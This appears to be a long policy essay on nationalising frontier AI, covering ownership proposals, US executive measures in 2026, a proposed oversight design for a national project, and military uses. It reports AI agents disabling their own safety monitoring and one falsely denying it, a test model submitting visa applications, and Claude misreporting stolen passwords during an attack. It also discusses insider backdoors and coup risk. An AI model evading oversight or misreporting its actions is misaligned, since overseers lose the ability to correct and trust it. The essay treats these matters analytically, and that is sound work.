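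When several companies hold highly capable models, a thief also has more chances to steal one. If five companies had equally good models and each had a 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%, assuming the thefts were independent. A single project would be safer if its risk stayed below 41%, and state protection might bring it well below that.

The Manhattan Project gives reason to doubt that a single authority could keep its secrets. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, was secret, isolated and under military guard. Historians had long known that Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass spied there for the Soviet Union. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) reports that they confirmed a fourth wartime spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. The project's managers didn't know how badly they had failed.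 *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an internal history from 1944 which claimed that quick action had kept any substantial information from getting out.

All four men worked inside the secured site. Bringing the best people and the best model together makes it easier to keep outsiders out, but it also lets one disloyal insider reach everything. AI would also be easier to steal than the bomb was. After its spies passed on the designs, the Soviet Union still took years to produce plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it.

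### Technologies too destructive to leave to everyone

1. Some future technology may let a small group, or even one person, devastate civilisation.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it.
3. Only an authority that can watch and stop everybody could prevent this.

Therefore the world needs strong central control before such a technology arrives.

This simplifies an argument from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He counts as destruction anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

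His best-known example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few groups other than states can produce. If anyone could have made a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery, cities might not have survived. In 1930 nobody could have known whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, we will at some point invent something that makes devastation extremely likely, unless we leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in this condition now because states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to carry out nearly any act. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown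 that the hypothesis is true.

Highly capable AI could be dangerous if it helped ordinary people make weapons that now take a large team of experts. Some people add that every independent AI project is another chance of catastrophe, because one badly built system might be enough to cause it. On that view, five careful projects could be more dangerous than one.

A national project would solve only part of the problem Bostrom describes. In his easy-bomb example, the danger comes from individuals, whom states already police. But he also describes a world in which a state that strikes first with a new weapon can destroy its enemies and escape retaliation. Giving governments sole control of the technology would not help there, because the danger comes from governments, and controlling them would take an authority above them. A supporter of a national project who uses Bostrom's hypothesis to justify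 control over citizens should also accept its argument for control over states.

Having the best model wouldn't be enough for the authority to protect the public even from dangerous individuals, because open-weight models follow within months. It would also have to prevent everyone else from catching up. As an extreme example, Bostrom imagines requiring everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones that sends recordings to AI and human monitors. He acknowledges that a bad government could abuse it. Whether anything like this is worth considering depends heavily on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which remains unsettled.

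### Force belongs to an elected state

1. Highly capable AI is, or soon will be, a form of force comparable to nuclear weapons.
2. In a democracy, whoever holds such force must answer to voters.
3. The owners of a company don't.

Therefore an elected government should hold it.

Much of the current debate goes back to *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it absurd to let a startup control superintelligence. His reasons concerned China, theft and legitimacy. A government has courts, elections and a military chain of command that took centuries to develop, while a company's chief executive answers to a board. He expected the AI companies to keep a role, somewhat as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon.

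Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has long criticised the American security state, reaches a similar conclusion from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He attacks a bill that Anthropic is promoting. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he adds that the owners should get no compensation, because this is "a sovereignty question, and the people must win."

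Ackerman leaves open whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. The argument for state control holds only if they are building something powerful. If the industry were mostly a bubble, the state would have no powerful technology to take over, and prosecutors could deal with the fraud.

Adam Thierer makes the case against in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for a think tank that favours free markets. He opposes outright nationalisation and also smaller public shareholdings, and he sees four dangers:

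- **Less innovation.** Officials would choose which firms and technical approaches survive. Thierer points out that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago.
- **Favouritism.** Firms would compete to please politicians. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn, himself a Democrat, ran the board that set American air fares and routes, and concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that it had to be abolished.
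- **A weaker position abroad.** Thierer credits private investment for the American lead in AI and sees no sense in copying the methods of authoritarian rivals.
- **Control of speech.** People increasingly get information through AI, so a government with power over the models would have power over what people read. He cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked.

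His evidence on speech does the most damage to the argument from legitimacy, because it concerns how elected officials behave in practice. He also describes how the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. One could defend that decision, but it shows that a government with a stake in a company will use it for ordinary politics. Elections every few years are a weak check on how officials influence a chatbot's answers from day to day.

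The point about innovation is less persuasive to people who fear a race, since many of them want AI to develop more slowly. Thierer also does little to answer the vulnerable world hypothesis. The taxes and general regulations he prefers would suit an important industry, but probably not a technology that one customer could use to kill millions of people.

The premises about force also may not prove as much as supporters want. American companies build missiles but don't get to decide when to fire them. If highly capable AI is like a weapon, voters' representatives should decide what it is used for, but they could do that by law while companies kept building it.

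### Sharing the gains

1. AI may produce enormous wealth, and much of it may go to a few shareholders.
2. The public helped to create that wealth, because companies trained their models on what millions of people wrote and made.
3. If the public owned the companies, it would receive the profits.

Therefore the public should own them, at least in part.

The most detailed current proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, computing or robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the total. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue 100 more, reducing its existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%. Companies that also have non-AI businesses would first have to separate their AI business from the rest.

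Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each person in the United States. For comparison, Alaska's oil fund paid residents $1,000 each in 2025 and $3,284 in 2022. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, which they will until January 2027.

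According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, OpenAI head Sam Altman has suggested something much smaller: leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to American public funds. If this covered the same companies as Sanders's bill, the same 5% payout would come to about $100 a person.

The $1,000 depends on share prices holding up and on the fund having enough cash to pay it. The bill prohibits payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, and fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so a household could own a claim on a very valuable company and receive little from it for years.

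The gains could be shared without a single project and, for the most part, without public ownership. Sanders's bill keeps the companies separate and forbids the fund from using its votes to coordinate competitors. A tax on profits, or on the economy as a whole, could fund the same dividend. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* objects that Washington would get a share of the profits but also become part owner of companies that shape what Americans read and believe.

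One reason to prefer ownership, though, is that votes and shares may be among the few forms of bargaining power ordinary people have left if AI does most of the work. A later government might also find it harder to take away shares than to repeal a tax credit. But the shares would belong to a government fund, and Congress would decide on each payment. Drago and Laine's comparison with oil applies here too, since the state itself would depend on AI dividends.

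### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh several of these arguments against each other in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). By "Western" they mostly mean American. They compare merging the leading projects into one, or shutting down all but one, with keeping several under government oversight.

A single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might compete with each other, and regulation could limit racing between separate projects. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

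The larger the American lead over China, the less the United States needs to hurry. Pooling all Western computing power might extend the lead, so faster progress now could allow a pause later, at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The merged American project could also be slow and bureaucratic. And if Washington had created it to beat China, a pause might be politically impossible even with a comfortable lead. Belfield similarly worries that other states would fear a national project and respond with a race in which everyone takes shortcuts.

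**Security.** One project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them, although a very large project could have more staff and buildings to guard than several small ones combined. It would also attract more serious attacks, possibly earlier, before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would do more to protect model weights from minor thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a hard target and would have more reason to try.

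A coup would be easier with a single AI project than with several competing ones. The project would have more resources than any one competitor would, and there would be no outside experts with similar systems who could expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best AI cheaply, or at all, which would leave everyone else weaker. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Careful design could help, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But the project's leaders could reverse that policy, whereas competing firms have to sell good products to survive.

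Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They think China would speed up in response, which would cancel much of the safety benefit. They also think the government could regulate racing at home and secure several projects well enough.

They list five ways this could be wrong. Good security might be possible only for a single project. Regulators might fail to restrain the companies. China might lack the chips to respond. It might be possible to design a central project that couldn't abuse its power, though they hadn't seen a convincing plan for this. The danger from AI itself might outweigh the danger from the people who control it. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many others in the field put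 it.

Their optimism about regulation looks less justified two years later. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to safety audits, but as Gan points out, it carries no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development. If the government will ask no more than that of several projects, one of the main reasons for keeping several no longer holds. On the other hand, a government this reluctant to regulate companies might not run its own project very carefully.

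They also reject the argument that a single project is inevitable and we may as well start designing a good one. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but the market can support two if the revenue is more than twice the cost of building AGI. The government can meet its security needs through contracts and partnerships. It could also keep the leading project from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computation used for its best model.

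They advise worrying less about the number of projects and more about how well each is run. A central body might do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several companies might need a central body's approval before training anything much more capable. Both arrangements would give a public authority control over the most dangerous step and leave the rest to others.

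### Does the owner control the AI?

Owning an AI doesn't guarantee control over it, though most people in this debate assume it does. The company's board, its staff or the AI itself can act against the owner's wishes.

Under Sanders's bill, the public fund would hold exactly half of each company's votes, enough to block a decision but not to force one through. Because it would own shares rather than the model weights, it would depend on managers to tell it what the company had built. Full nationalisation would remove the other shareholders, but the government would still depend on a few engineers. Hadshar and Davidson warn that someone inside a project might train its AI to serve them secretly. With only one project, there would be fewer independent experts to notice this.

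Developers can't yet guarantee that AI will follow instructions. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its own agents, running on computers it owned, had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied having done so.

Transferring ownership wouldn't fix this, and could make it worse if the new owner knew less about AI or was in more of a hurry. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a central project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

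If nobody can control highly capable AI, an elected government doesn't hold the force its voters authorised, and the public can't count on the AI's dividends. This problem weakens the argument about racing less, because a single project could at least choose to slow down. But Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that a team can make its AI completely safe by giving up some speed, and no one yet knows how to do that for highly capable AI. Even under Gan's common rule, a 6% chance of catastrophe remains after nearly six years of slow progress.

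The main argument against a single authority also depends on AI being controllable. A dictator can't use an AI that doesn't obey, so the danger that most worries Hadshar and Davidson arises only if someone solves the control problem. People who think it will probably go unsolved have reason to care less about which humans own the AI and more about whether those humans would stop building it. For them, the main advantage of a single project is that one decision could halt it, and the main drawback is that a government would probably have set it up to win a race.

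## How would a government take control, and how far has the United States gone?

A government that wants control of the most capable AI can begin as a customer of the company that makes it, and it has several stronger powers short of outright ownership. In the United States, the president can use some of these powers alone, while others need a new law. A measure is more likely to need a new law if it takes more from the company's owners.

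### Powers that leave the companies in place

Procurement is the weakest way for a government to take control. Without any new law, an agency can refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts its terms. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". In June 2026 he signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence services that should make the government a bigger customer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a push to adapt the best commercial and open-source systems. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, reports that the Pentagon is to bring in advanced models faster and from several vendors. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily drop one that rejects its terms. But a company can still refuse, as Anthropic did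 in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use, and the terms cover only what the government buys.

Export controls are much stronger. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before an American company sends sensitive technology abroad. It can do this by publishing a general rule or by notifying a single company in writing that a particular product now needs a licence. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Congress exempted these decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court, so a company can argue little more than that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the Act.

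However, the controls give the government no direct say over what Americans do with a model inside the United States. They also generally don't apply to technology that anyone can obtain freely, so they largely don't cover open-weight models. Hosted models are harder to control because a customer who types questions into a website never receives the weights, and in advisory opinions from 2009 onwards the department treated remote computing as a service rather than an export. The department therefore has stronger legal authority to stop a shipment of chips than to stop a foreigner from using a chatbot.

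With pre-release access, officials test a model before the public gets it. The company usually has to agree, but a president can compel some reporting. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of their safety tests. But the order didn't require companies to run any particular test, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

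No existing law gives an agency the general power to license AI models. An agency that claimed this power under an older law would probably lose in court, because the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. Even a new law might conflict with the First Amendment. In a 2000 case about export limits on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights.

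### Powers over chips, shares and whole companies

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government might use the Act to reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else would have enough to train a frontier model. This would be close to nationalisation, but without a change of ownership.

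That reading is contested, especially if neither Congress nor the courts have approved it. The president can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government couldn't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them.

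A government could control computing power more precisely by building the rules into the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses two designs from RAND. One makes a chip stop working unless it holds a current licence, and the other prevents chips from being linked into large clusters. RAND expected such mechanisms to take several years to develop and deploy, though another group thinks it could build prototypes of a more flexible version in about 18 months. Chips already in use wouldn't have the locks, but at the recent rate of growth, a rule on new chips would cover more than half of all computing power within a year of taking effect. A bigger weakness is that other developers have been able to match a leading model a few months later with far less computation.

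The government can also buy shares, or take them in return for subsidies. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of support for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. Intel agreed to the deal, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest in the company but rather little control. Senator Sanders's bill goes much further because it would compel companies to hand over half their shares. Congress would have to pass it, and shareholders would almost certainly argue in court that the law took their property.

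Outright nationalisation raises the same objection most clearly. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation", normally the market price. The president also needs authorisation from Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. President Wilson, however, took over the railways in 1917 under a law passed the year before. The government compensated the owners and returned the railways in 1920.

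*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was planning for a valuation of more than $2 trillion and OpenAI was seeking money at about $1.4 trillion. Buying both companies at those prices would cost about $3.4 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government spends in a year. The government might argue for a lower price, since Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The purchase would include the model weights and the companies' contracts for chips and data centres, but not necessarily the researchers, who could resign.

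### A Manhattan Project proposal and a science programme

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the first official call for a national effort, recommending that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission compared the programme to the Manhattan Project, but it mostly wanted to pay private companies to do the work. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which would put those orders ahead of nearly everyone else's. The commission only advises Congress, and Congress didn't create the programme.

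A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission through Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government calls the mission a science initiative that unites 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories, though people sometimes describe it as the AI Manhattan Project that the commission had asked for. The order required the department to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform, and to use AI there for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

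The mission is spread over 278 projects, whereas a national AGI project would concentrate people and chips on one model. Its funding is also much too small for that. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced just over $320 million for the mission, less than a hundredth of what Belfield expects the largest computing clusters to cost. Participating companies keep their model weights and staff, and the order gives the department no authority over what they train elsewhere.

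The Genesis Mission could still make a national project easier to start later, because it gives the government computing power, secure sites and experience running large AI systems. The government says on its website that America is in a race, and for now it is relying on private companies to win it.

### An order without a licence, and a withdrawal

Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued at the start of June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the same week. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

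Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order within a week, arguing that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its decision, and those who object can sue. A voluntary arrangement has none of these steps because compliance is officially optional.

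The US government can restrict a company's AI models without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew them, and they became available again on 1 July.

Export law may help explain why an order about foreign use led Anthropic to withdraw the models. If letting a foreigner in California use a controlled model counts as an export, blocking foreign addresses isn't enough, and the company has to know every user's nationality. Few companies that sell subscriptions online know that. Some engineers who maintain the models may also be foreign citizens.

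The ban harmed foreign customers who had done nothing wrong. A business in Germany or Japan that had built a product on Fable would have had to switch to another model or suspend the product, with no way to know how long the ban would last. The models have since returned, but customers now know that the American government can cut them off at very short notice.

Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the episode as further evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable regulatory system. The timing supports that view, since the administration stopped two models that were already on the market less than two weeks after disclaiming any licensing requirement. A licensing regulator would normally have examined the models before release, when stopping them would have disrupted far fewer people.

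OpenAI then initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The term is a fair description of the government's power, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its best models has good reason to treat a request as an order. It describes the procedure less accurately, because an applicant for an ordinary licence knows the criteria and can usually appeal against a refusal.

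The details of the voluntary framework came in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle the details, and that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), describes a classified threshold and a role for "trusted partners". Two months later, Conner still found it unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether a participating company could share its model with other governments. In November the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

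### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The document is one page long. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". From the description by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the layers appear to be:

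1. internal controls on how the company develops and uses its AI
2. internal auditors who check those controls
3. an independent external auditor who checks them again
4. a committee of the company's board that evaluates both sets of reports.

Government officials have no role in any of the four steps. A board committee that receives an alarming report may stop a project or decide that the risk is worth taking. Rugaber and colleagues note that some companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

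Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its signatories left open turning the steps into law later, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". On the same day Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. He said the contest with China would have no second place, although the two countries had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the danger to Americans.

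On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force's members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

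The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the president's science advisers will write a report for the Force on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael of the Pentagon, one of the Force's leaders, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

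The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Nobody discussed new laws or rules at the first meeting, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. After June, though, companies know that the Commerce Department could act against them under export law.

Congress may become more active. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee could subpoena the unpublished framework without any new law. A licensing law or a bill like Sanders's would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* also requires a report to Congress by 31 January 2027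 on the findings of a Pentagon committee on the future of AI, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

### Is this control for the public's benefit?

By the end of 2026 the United States had moved some way from voluntary commitments towards licensing, but it had no national project. The government could delay or stop a model's release, though it didn't own the leading models, choose what companies trained, or set the purposes of the AI they sold to the public.

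| Measure | Who decides | Published rules | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | The Energy Department | An executive order | Congress, through the budget |
| Withdrawal of 12 June | The Commerce Department | Export law, but no public test for AI models | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Testing framework | The companies and federal officials | None | None that is public |
| September accord | The companies | One page of commitments | External auditors |
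| Super Intelligence Force | Officials who report to the president | No rules for companies so far | Congress, if it holds hearings |

The measures that affect frontier models most have the weakest public rules. Some of this secrecy is understandable, because a rival could learn what to look for from a published test for dangerous cyber skills. A threshold written into law might be out of date within a year, and an official who believes a model is dangerous can't wait for Congress. But these reasons don't explain why the government couldn't publish the procedure, the grounds for a refusal and a right of appeal, even if it kept the tests secret.

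The administration may well have had a good reason to stop Mythos and Fable in June, but without published criteria, the public can't tell whether it acted for public safety or to punish a company that had quarrelled with it. A later president could use the same power for either purpose. So the government has some control over AI, but little requires it to use that control for the public's benefit.

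China has put more of its rules in writing than the United States, but they control speech and the release of AI much more than the building of powerful models. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the Chinese public. What a service produces must uphold "core socialist values", and if the service could shape public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt AI that a company develops without offering it to the public. China leaves the building of powerful models largely to competing companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but these companies are less independent than American ones. A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services, and because the courts answer to the Communist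 Party, companies have less chance of stopping the state from breaking its own rules.

### What a national project would need

If the United States created a national project, it would need rules for people inside the government as well as for companies. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out the most detailed design, based partly on interviews with experts, but takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea.

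A board of civilians with the technical knowledge to judge AI risks would have the final word on safety. Congress would give it legal authority to stop the project from training a larger model or using one for a given kind of research. The Manhattan Project had no comparable board. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they weren't full members and nobody had to follow their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board like the one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party.

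The project would have to stop at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model internally, and whenever the model gets access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make such a case for AI much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a project following these rules would have to pause.

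Because an emergency might require action before a board could meet, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, with a written justification due within about an hour. A spy or a disgruntled employee could sabotage work by pretending to be worried, but this would delay it by only an hour or so, while the consequences of failing to stop a dangerous model might be irreversible.

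The people in charge also need to hear bad news. Staff would report at fixed intervals, each time computation increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a worrying ability on a set list. Urgent warnings would use a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies created in the 1950s to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with their managers could have someone else argue their case anonymously, and the law would protect whistleblowers, including contractors' employees.

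Hastings-Woodhouse would separate several jobs that a hurried project might combine. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe while others decided what to do about it, so that people who wanted to continue couldn't adjust the estimate. Auditors with technical expertise would look for flaws in the safety work. The office that tracked China's progress would be separate from the teams building the AI, because those teams might exaggerate the threat to get more money or permission to move faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful than they should have been.

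For security, the project would train its models in data centres with no connection to outside networks. It would also prepare for theft of the model weights, because nobody can recall them once they have leaked. The same planning office would have detailed plans for responding to a Chinese breakthrough, a threat of war and an attempted coup by people inside the project.

If using AI to do AI research made development 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking to keep up. The project would therefore cap the speed-up at a level its staff could supervise. A separate team, perhaps at a national laboratory, would work on ways to verify an international agreement, in case the government decided it was better to stop development than to try to win the race.

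These rules are much stricter than any that now apply to American AI companies, but they mainly protect against accidents. Although the board could rule that a model was too dangerous to run, it would have no say over how the government used a model that passed. The president could therefore still direct a safe and obedient AI against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider danger of concentrated power for others to address.

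## What would it change in war and deterrence?

A government that controlled the best AI would probably give it to its armed forces early. Some benefits would come quickly, because an army can copy software onto as many computers as it owns. Others would need sensors, missiles and factories that take years to build, and rivals would use those years to respond.

The first problem in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND (2025), is a "wonder weapon" that suddenly gives its owner a decisive advantage, for example through a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back in kind. They also point out that breakthroughs have rarely changed the military balance at once, and that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than having it first. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, for instance,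 but Germany used them best in 1940.

### Cyber operations

AI can check far more software for flaws than human experts have time to read, and it can turn a flaw into a working attack within hours. Some of the best evidence of this skill comes from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes and digital signatures. A digital signature proves who issued a message or software update, so an attacker who forged one could pass off malicious software as genuine.

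Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength, and finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

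Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. If a new attack halves the strength to 64 bits, the attacker needs only about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps, which a large data centre could manage.

HAWK had not been deployed, so the attack exposed nobody's secrets, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. A military would care more about whether AI can get into a working network, stay there unnoticed and disable something important at a chosen moment. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, but models have improved a great deal since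 then.

Cyberattacks on military systems are limited by physical access. The most important systems often have no connection to the internet, so someone has to carry the attack inside. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, depended on detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment and a way into computers cut off from the internet. An attacker also can't test the attack on the real target beforehand. A government that tried to disable a rival's whole arsenal would therefore risk retaliation against its own cities if the software failed on systems where it had never run.

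Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own code. Since many organisations take months to install fixes, the danger is probably greatest soon after a new model appears, when its owner knows of flaws nobody else has found.

### Intelligence and targeting

Governments collect far more images and intercepted messages than their analysts can examine. AI can translate the messages, compare material of both kinds and identify what has changed since the previous day.

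American forces already use AI to find and rank targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System draws on large amounts of classified data, and it used Claude during the 2026 bombing campaign in Iran, according to Washington Post reporting cited by McNamee. GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026) says the technology lets forces process five times as many targets per day.

That figure measures how much goes through the system, and more targets don't necessarily mean more useful strikes. A force with 1,000 long-range missiles can hit at most 1,000 points, whether its target list has 2,000 entries or 10,000, although a better list would help it choose. Human checking is another limit. If an officer used to have ten minutes for each target and the same staff now handle five times as many, the officer has two minutes for each. The military can add staff, check less carefully or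 let the AI do more of the checking, but only adding staff keeps human judgement at its old level.

### Mass autonomous weapons

A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot and a radio link, which the enemy can jam, but a drone that can recognise and follow a target needs neither during the last part of its flight. If drones were autonomous enough, a few people could send out thousands of them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, which concerns his company's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei (2026) distinguishes partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, from fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He thinks fully autonomous weapons may eventually prove critical to defence, but that frontier models aren't reliable enough to run them today.

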